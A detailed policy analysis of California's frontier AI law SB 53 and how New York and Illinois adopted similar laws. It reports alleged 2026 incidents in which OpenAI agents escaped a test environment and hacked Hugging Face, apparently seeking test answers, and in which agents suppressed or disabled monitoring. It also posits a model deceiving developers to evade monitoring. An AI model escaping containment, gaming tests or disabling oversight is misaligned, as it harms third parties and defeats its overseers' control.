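Vogel considers car emissions the prime example of the California effect, according to a radio report by Ma and Woods (2022). Air pollution in Los Angeles was very bad in the 1970s, and California wanted permission to set stricter standards than the federal government's. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but it lets California ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards only if they copy them exactly, so each state can choose only between the federal standards and California's.

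Many states chose California's vehicle emission rules. In 1991, the northeastern states in a regional body on ozone pollution pledged to adopt California's low-emission vehicle programme, according to the environmental consultancy MJB&A (2018).

California's car emission standards spread across the United States largely because other legislatures and agencies adopted them, and because Congress had limited the choice to two sets of standards. This makes them weaker evidence for the market route than they first appear, as does Bradford's observation that companies make different versions of cars for different markets, using different technologies to meet regional emission standards. The system is also fragile because it depends on federal permission. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's waivers, and California sued.

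Researchers haven't found the same pattern across environmental policy either. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) tested whether other states followed changes in the cost of California's pollution controls from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role" for California. Because they measured overall spending on pollution control, their result doesn't rule out a California effect for cars, but it suggests that cars were unusual. The evidence for cars is more favourable between countries. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with standards rising as developing countries export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission rules.

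AI regulation has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act's two options, because no federal statute gives California a special position or requires states that borrow its law to keep the text identical. New York could take most of SB 53 and change the reporting deadline, so states can copy a law and still end up with a patchwork of different rules.

### Consumer privacy

California enacted the first comprehensive state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018. Many people assume that other states then copied it. *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* (Shadid, 2025), for example, says that California's privacy laws inspired similar ones across the country and describes SB 53 as an attempt to repeat the process.

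Later state privacy laws, however, did not follow California's model. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, counted 19 comprehensive state laws by December 2025, 18 of which followed a framework that began as a bill in Washington State. Washington never passed the bill, mostly because its legislators could not agree on whether to let individuals sue, but Virginia enacted a version in 2021 and other states adapted it. By Francis's estimate, the 18 laws covered about 108 million people, compared with about 39 million under California's.

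Louisiana, Oklahoma, Alabama and Vermont passed privacy laws in the first half of 2026. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) finds that they largely follow the same consensus framework. Adding these four to Francis's count gives 23 laws, 22 of which belong to the family that Virginia started. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counts 24 by including Florida. Francis excludes Florida because most of its law applies only to certain companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

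Virginia's model is friendlier to business than California's. Only the attorney general enforces it, whereas California also has a dedicated privacy agency. Virginia defines a "sale" of personal data as an exchange for money, while California also counts exchanges for other things of value. But Virginia is stricter on sensitive data, such as health information. It requires companies to get consent before they use this data, while California lets people object afterwards.

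Francis suggests that California's law was a poor model because it kept changing. The legislature passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, voters amended it by another initiative in 2020, and regulators have added to it since. Francis also mentions coordinated lobbying for the Washington framework as a possible cause. It's hard to tell how much each mattered, since a stable text that companies liked would have appealed to cautious legislators even without lobbying.

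California still persuaded other states that they needed a privacy law, although they took most of their text from elsewhere. Francis cites research by Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, who found that states considering privacy bills were responding more to California than to Europe. Colorado and Connecticut added some of California's provisions to the Washington framework, including the broader definition of a sale. They also required companies to honour browser settings that tell websites not to sell a visitor's data.

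Those states' laws started from a common, business-friendly text but soon diverged, and some have become stricter than California's. Maryland, Connecticut, Virginia and Oregon now ban the sale of precise location data, according to Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026).

For frontier AI, SB 53 may be usefully compared to Virginia's privacy law, which industry could also accept. CSIS found that the state bills that succeeded were modest and mirrored what companies already did. No state has enacted anything like the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, California's stricter bill. SB 53 was also the first frontier AI law, whereas in privacy California had passed the first comprehensive state law before Virginia passed its own.

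### Did the same people write the laws?

Several states could pass similar laws without copying California. Vogel and Kagan describe four explanations for similar policies, drawn from the political scientist Colin Bennett. Officials may imitate another government, or they may belong to the same network of experts. Governments may also agree on common rules, or outside groups may press them all to adopt the same policy. The frontier AI laws could have come from a shared network and shared pressure, with California merely passing its law first.

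CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice for AI models, a proposal from Anthropic, and commitments that 20 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All nine documents contained the same core duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Anthropic had published its first such framework in September 2023, so these ideas did not originate in SB 53. CSIS describes their development as a "coevolution" between governments and companies.

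Both bills also lost the same provision. New York's original bill required outside evaluations of models, but the final version did not. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage. This could have happened because companies raised the same objection in both states, or because the legislators were watching each other.

Dunne describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently coordinated because they share scope, definitions and duties. The laws would look just as similar if New York and Illinois had copied California's without speaking to anyone there.

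New York offers the most direct evidence, and it supports both explanations. If Encode's Nathan Calvin is right about OpenAI's lobbying of Governor Hochul, a company active in both states brought California's text to New York. California still mattered, because OpenAI could ask for the specific terms of a law already enacted there.

But OpenAI was using California's milder law to weaken a stricter bill, which is not the race to the top that Vogel described. Vogel and Kagan write that Delaware's minimum standards became the maximum for other states, and California's law seems to have had a similar effect in New York.

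Comparing the bills' drafts could help distinguish copying from shared authorship. If New York and Illinois copied California, their bills should contain wording and arbitrary choices that first appeared in SB 53, and should have become more like it after September 2025. If the same people supplied the ideas, the common passages should also appear in earlier drafts, company proposals or advocates' model language. Emails between legislative offices and lobbyists would be stronger evidence. A similar law from a state where none of the usual companies and groups had been active would also be stronger evidence, because only copying could easily explain it.

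Neither explanation shows that California changed how companies behave in other states. To test that, a researcher would need to compare what each developer published and tested before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A company that had no safety framework and then adopted one for all its models would be much stronger evidence of a de facto California effect than a company that already had a thorough one.

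Amendments will provide another test. If California's legislature updates SB 53's definitions and other states then make the same change without a common campaign for it, they are probably following California. If the change appears in several states at once, or in Illinois first, the shared network is the more likely cause.

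## What has California required of frontier AI developers, and how did it get there?

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 and would have let the state hold developers liable when their models caused harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. It had been in force for less than a year when California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents. Three weeks later, legislators introduced bills that would go much further than SB 1047.

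### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to turn such a model off and a yearly outside audit of their compliance. The direct-control limit mattered most to companies that publish their model weights, because they can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

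The bill also covered companies that supply computing power for training and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, as Newsom (2024) noted in his veto message.

*Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), from co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, called the bill the country's most promising opportunity to put responsible guardrails on AI development. The usual argument for liability is that the company that trains a model knows the most about it and can prevent harm most cheaply, but may skip precautions if somebody else will bear the cost of that harm. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, agreed that AI safety rules were critical but argued that this bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. Its members had some reason to worry, because nobody can foresee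 every use of a general-purpose model, so a developer that faces liability may release less.

Newsom had two main objections to SB 1047. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where their capabilities are heading.

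Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, doesn't really answer either objection. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, adds a revenue test for the heaviest duties, and applies regardless of what customers do with the model. In the bill's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. The biggest difference between the two bills is how much they require of developers, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than the faults he listed, although by then he had also received the expert advice he wanted.

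### The expert report and a second bill

That advice came from the working group Newsom appointed after the veto, which published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, traces SB 53's approach to the working group's report. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

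The approach is meant to solve what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who regulate a fast-moving technology too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law gives legislators information they can use to write better rules later.

The Carnegie study's defence of this approach is well informed but not disinterested. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires.

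Wiener also wrote SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Assembly amended the bill on September 5, 2025, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29. Some bill trackers list September 12 as the date it became law, a day before the Senate's final vote.

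### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, places some duties on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places many more on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Summaries often fail to distinguish the two groups. Even the legislature's analysis describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers, although the text imposes it on all frontier developers.

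Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
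- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that people could already find elsewhere and lawful activity by the federal government.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of its own staff using its models. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

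Under the statute, each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. It must then comply with them, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

Every frontier developer must publish a short **transparency report** when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model to outside users. The report covers basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and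 why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A company that keeps a model for its own staff does not have to publish a transparency report, because under the statute a model is deployed only when third parties can use it. However, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

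**Incident reports.** All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
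2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can also report incidents.

**Honesty and whistleblowers.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not punish an employee for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. These whistleblower protections cover only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety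 incidents, although an older California law protects other workers who report violations. An employee who sues must show that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates.

SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53. The attorney general might still sue it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

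SB 53 also sets up a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and estimate its cost. The cluster would give researchers and others outside the largest companies access to the computing power that AI work needs. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, but these provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

### Two developers compared

Two independent companies that each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, are both frontier developers. If one had $2 billion in revenue last year and the other had $200 million, only the first is a large frontier developer.

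| Duty under SB 53 | Developer with $2 billion | Developer with $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | Basic facts only |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
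| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Maximum SB 53 civil penalty | $1 million per violation | None |

The smaller company could train a model as dangerous as its rival's without publishing any plan for managing the danger. It would take on the full set of duties the year after its revenue passed $500 million, or immediately if it became an affiliate of a company whose revenue exceeded that amount the previous year. The maximum penalty for the larger company is 0.05% of its annual revenue.

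### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The legislature had found that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer abandon or ignore its framework without legal risk.

Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The attorney general must start publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports that year.

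The best-known incident of 2026 shows how narrow the reporting duty is. In July, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models when its AI agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

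No account describes a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the attack could probably qualify only under the fourth heading, deception of the developer. OpenAI could argue that the exception for tests applies because the test was designed to elicit hacking. The state could answer that the test was not designed to make agents escape and attack another company, but it would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

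In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a web page introducing her new bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes that it is unclear whether this attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. She points out that much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies' voluntary reports. She is arguing for a stricter law, but the statute's wording supports her.

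A later disclosure may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply, though the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

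Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. The company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint.

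An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, but Bonta's complaint accuses the company of stonewalling. No court has ruled on these claims.

The complaint's cover page names the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as the basis for the suit, not SB 53. Bonta may have preferred them because they don't require him to prove that an incident met SB 53's definitions. They also let a court do more than impose a fine. The state wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents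 as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them differently.

Bonta's office is still monitoring developers' compliance with SB 53, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). But California's most prominent action against a frontier developer so far relies on general laws that any state could have, and on an investigation that began after the attack became public.

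### Did the late amendments weaken the law?

Critics of SB 53 mostly object to the removal of provisions before passage, including the outside audits in the July 2025 version. The final text requires a large developer only to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how much they were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that they were not involved.

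The statute also contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The definition that governs reports to the state covers stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured, while the one in the whistleblower chapter also covers property damage. The broader wording may be left over from an earlier draft. Under the narrower definition, a developer would have no clear duty to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a frontier model's weights until someone was killed or injured.

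In *RTFB*, a commentary on the new California bills, Mowshowitz (2026) says Bauer-Kahan's proposal brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Mowshowitz wants strict limits on AI development, and would probably have found the July version too weak as well.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that a modest law can prepare the way for a stronger one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step, and want California to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Defenders can also argue that Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and might have vetoed one with audits too, leaving developers with no enforceable duty to publish a framework.

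The political reply seems the stronger of the two. So far, little public information supports the argument that SB 53 would generate evidence, since most of what is known about the 2026 incidents came from voluntary disclosure and the attorney general's investigation. The law may have produced useful confidential reports, and the first summaries will give some indication. But the Office of Emergency Services can't learn much about incidents that fall outside the law's definition. SB 53 also gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand its records, so the state has to trust much of what companies say without being able to verify it.

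### Who may audit a developer?

California returned to auditing in the first half of September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The sponsors had presented the bills in June as a pair that would set standards for independent assessments of AI, according to Webster (2026) in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*.

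SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for AI auditors. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued later that month, describes the certification system as the first in the nation.

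Auditing remains voluntary for frontier developers in California. The two laws address who is qualified to perform audits. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or investors, or because Illinois requires one, though Illinois would not necessarily accept a California-certified auditor.

Setting standards for auditors before requiring audits makes some sense, because if California had required audits in 2025, developers could have hired almost anyone. But when audits are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Even under rules on independence, an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may also be reluctant to lose the client.

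### The bills for 2027

Newsom's September order also told his administration to recommend stronger safety rules. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), the recommendations released on November 18 would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposed shutdown power is stronger than the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier and which only required developers to be able to turn off their own models.

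Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session. The main one to amend SB 53 is Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would change the law as follows:

| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
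| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside evaluation | Developer describes what it does | State assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| State emergency orders | None | State may suspend a model's training, use or release |

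AB 1 would also extend incident reporting to cover loss of control like that seen in summer 2026, and would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before their own staff use it. The change from revenue to research spending could matter a lot for companies like the smaller developer in the example above. With $200 million in revenue, that developer is exempt from SB 53's main duties, but it would be a large developer under AB 1 if it spent just over $100 million of its investors' money on research.

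Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, aims to control the pace of AI development. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power a developer devotes to frontier research. It could also delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, or require a minimum share of computing power for risk reduction. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, writes that it could seriously slow the growth of AI capabilities and that this is its purpose.

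A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the senators' package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Another proposal would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) from Focal News, a local outlet.

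None of these bills is law. The legislature begins its main work on January 4, 2027, and any bill it passes will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on AI legislation. AB 1 seems to have the better prospects, since the Assembly's speaker is a co-author and the bill builds on an existing law.

Supporters of SB 27 argue that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at Becker's press conference, said developers neglect basic safety practices because they can't risk falling behind. A limit that binds every competitor would remove that excuse, but it would require a state emergency agency to decide how much research is safe, with little experience to guide it. Mowshowitz cites an OpenAI employee who says AB 1 seems good but worries about SB 27's caps on the share of computing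 power that goes to research.

SB 27 would also give the companies a much better reason to leave California than SB 53 did, because a cap on research could cause a developer to lose its lead over competitors in Texas or China. Moving the work elsewhere would help only if the cap were limited to research done in the state.

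## Why did New York and Illinois pass laws like California's?

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so New York didn't set out to copy California. Its bill was also much stricter than SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a replacement text that follows California's law almost clause by clause. In 2026, Illinois started with the text that California and New York largely shared and added the outside audits that both had considered and dropped.

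### New York's stricter bill

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in the New York State Senate in March 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have required developers to have a yearly outside audit and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers.

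Legislators had removed the audits and whistleblower protections by the time they passed the bill in June. The New York State Senate's June version kept the release ban and a duty to put safeguards in place before releasing a model. CSIS writes that outside evaluation was removed from the signed text because of fierce opposition, but the drafts show that it was gone before the bill reached Hochul. Her negotiations therefore can't explain its removal, though lobbying of the legislature might.

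When the bill passed the State Senate, Gounardes (2025) compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted in *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* that the bill would face a lobbying campaign like the one against SB 1047.

### What the amendment changed

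New York's governor can agree on changes with legislators, sign the original bill, and have the legislature pass the changes in the new year as a "chapter amendment". Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and its amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The stricter June text was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so it may have been in force for about a week before she signed the amendment.

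The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the earlier text and started again:

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
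| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of training computation costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of training computation costs | $30 million | $3 million |

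For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training computation, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

The amendment also dropped a requirement to keep records of safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The final law doesn't cover smaller models made by distillation (training a model on a larger one's outputs), as the June bill did, unless they cross the computation threshold themselves. The June bill would have imposed every duty on a startup that had spent $150 million on training but earned little, while the final law imposes only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer.

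The change to incident reporting may matter most. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of model weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's four narrower categories, so a developer must report stolen weights only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have fitted the June definition much better than the final one, because nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. The attorney general would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm.

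The amended act is stronger than the June bill in a few places. It adds loss of control to the kinds of catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks from using their own models internally. It also prohibits false or misleading statements unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, while the June bill prohibited only those that a developer made knowingly.

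Unlike California, New York also created a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office every two years, name their major owners and pay for its running costs. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, without new legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions.

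Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that aligning the law with California's weakened it, and the change did weaken the rules on what developers may release, what they must report and how much they can be fined. The release ban that the amendment removed might have done little in practice, because the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state would probably have disagreed only after something went wrong. But that doesn't justify the lower fines or the narrower definition of an incident.

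New York almost certainly worked from California's text. Its legislative findings repeat several of SB 53's nearly word for word. New York also moved the duty to report on internal use to a different section, but a cross-reference in the act still points to the section where the duty would be if the act had followed California's order.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators considered very different bills in early 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined rules for frontier developers with child-protection plans for large chatbot providers.

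The legislature instead passed SB 315, which Didech sponsored in the House. The bill neither shields developers from liability nor regulates chatbots for children. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that it passed overwhelmingly in late May, helped by a key voice's "sudden change of heart", apparently OpenAI's endorsement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

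Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Springfield Business Journal. Didech argued that governments had built safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel without banning them, the Daily Herald reported.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes its main definitions from California and its fines, 72-hour deadline and registration system from New York. It also copies a mistake in New York's law, which penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering but doesn't define that term.

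Illinois's audit clause closely resembles the one in Gounardes's March 2025 draft. Both let a new large developer wait 90 days before hiring an auditor, require the lead auditor's signature, and make the developer keep the report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Probably either Illinois's drafters worked from New York's abandoned clause or both clauses came from the same source, as one would expect if a shared network of people helped write these laws.

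From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, disclosure and honesty, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

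The audit checks compliance and doesn't directly test whether a model is safe. If a developer promises very little in its framework, an auditor could find that it kept every promise. The state is also entitled only to a redacted report, whereas New York's March 2025 draft would have let the attorney general see the full version. Still, an auditor who reads internal records could discover that a company had ignored its own thresholds, which California's emergency office has no power to find out itself.

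MultiState notes that the delay gives auditors about a year and a half to develop expertise. Summaries of the law often omit that the same delay applies to the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. The delay has little effect on what companies publish, since California already requires them to publish a framework, but Illinois can't enforce its own requirement until 2028.

Illinois's act prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers in much the same words as California's, but it does not list retaliation among its punishable violations or create a right to sue. An employee would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

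### The three laws side by side

The entries below come from the New York and Illinois acts and from California's SB 53, officially the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Anyone training a model with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts university research | Same thresholds as California |
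| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or loss of control | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same, but must describe practices "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
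| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff, who can sue; large developers need an anonymous channel | No provision | Protects safety staff, but gives no right to sue; large developers need an anonymous channel |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
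| Maximum civil penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney general; emergency management agency for registration |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

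### An incident on a Monday

Suppose a large developer has released a model nationwide. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The deception happened in ordinary use, not in a test, and clearly shows an increased risk of catastrophe. Nobody has been hurt or is in immediate danger.

| State | Who must be told | Deadline |
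|---|---|---|
| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| Illinois | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency), and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |

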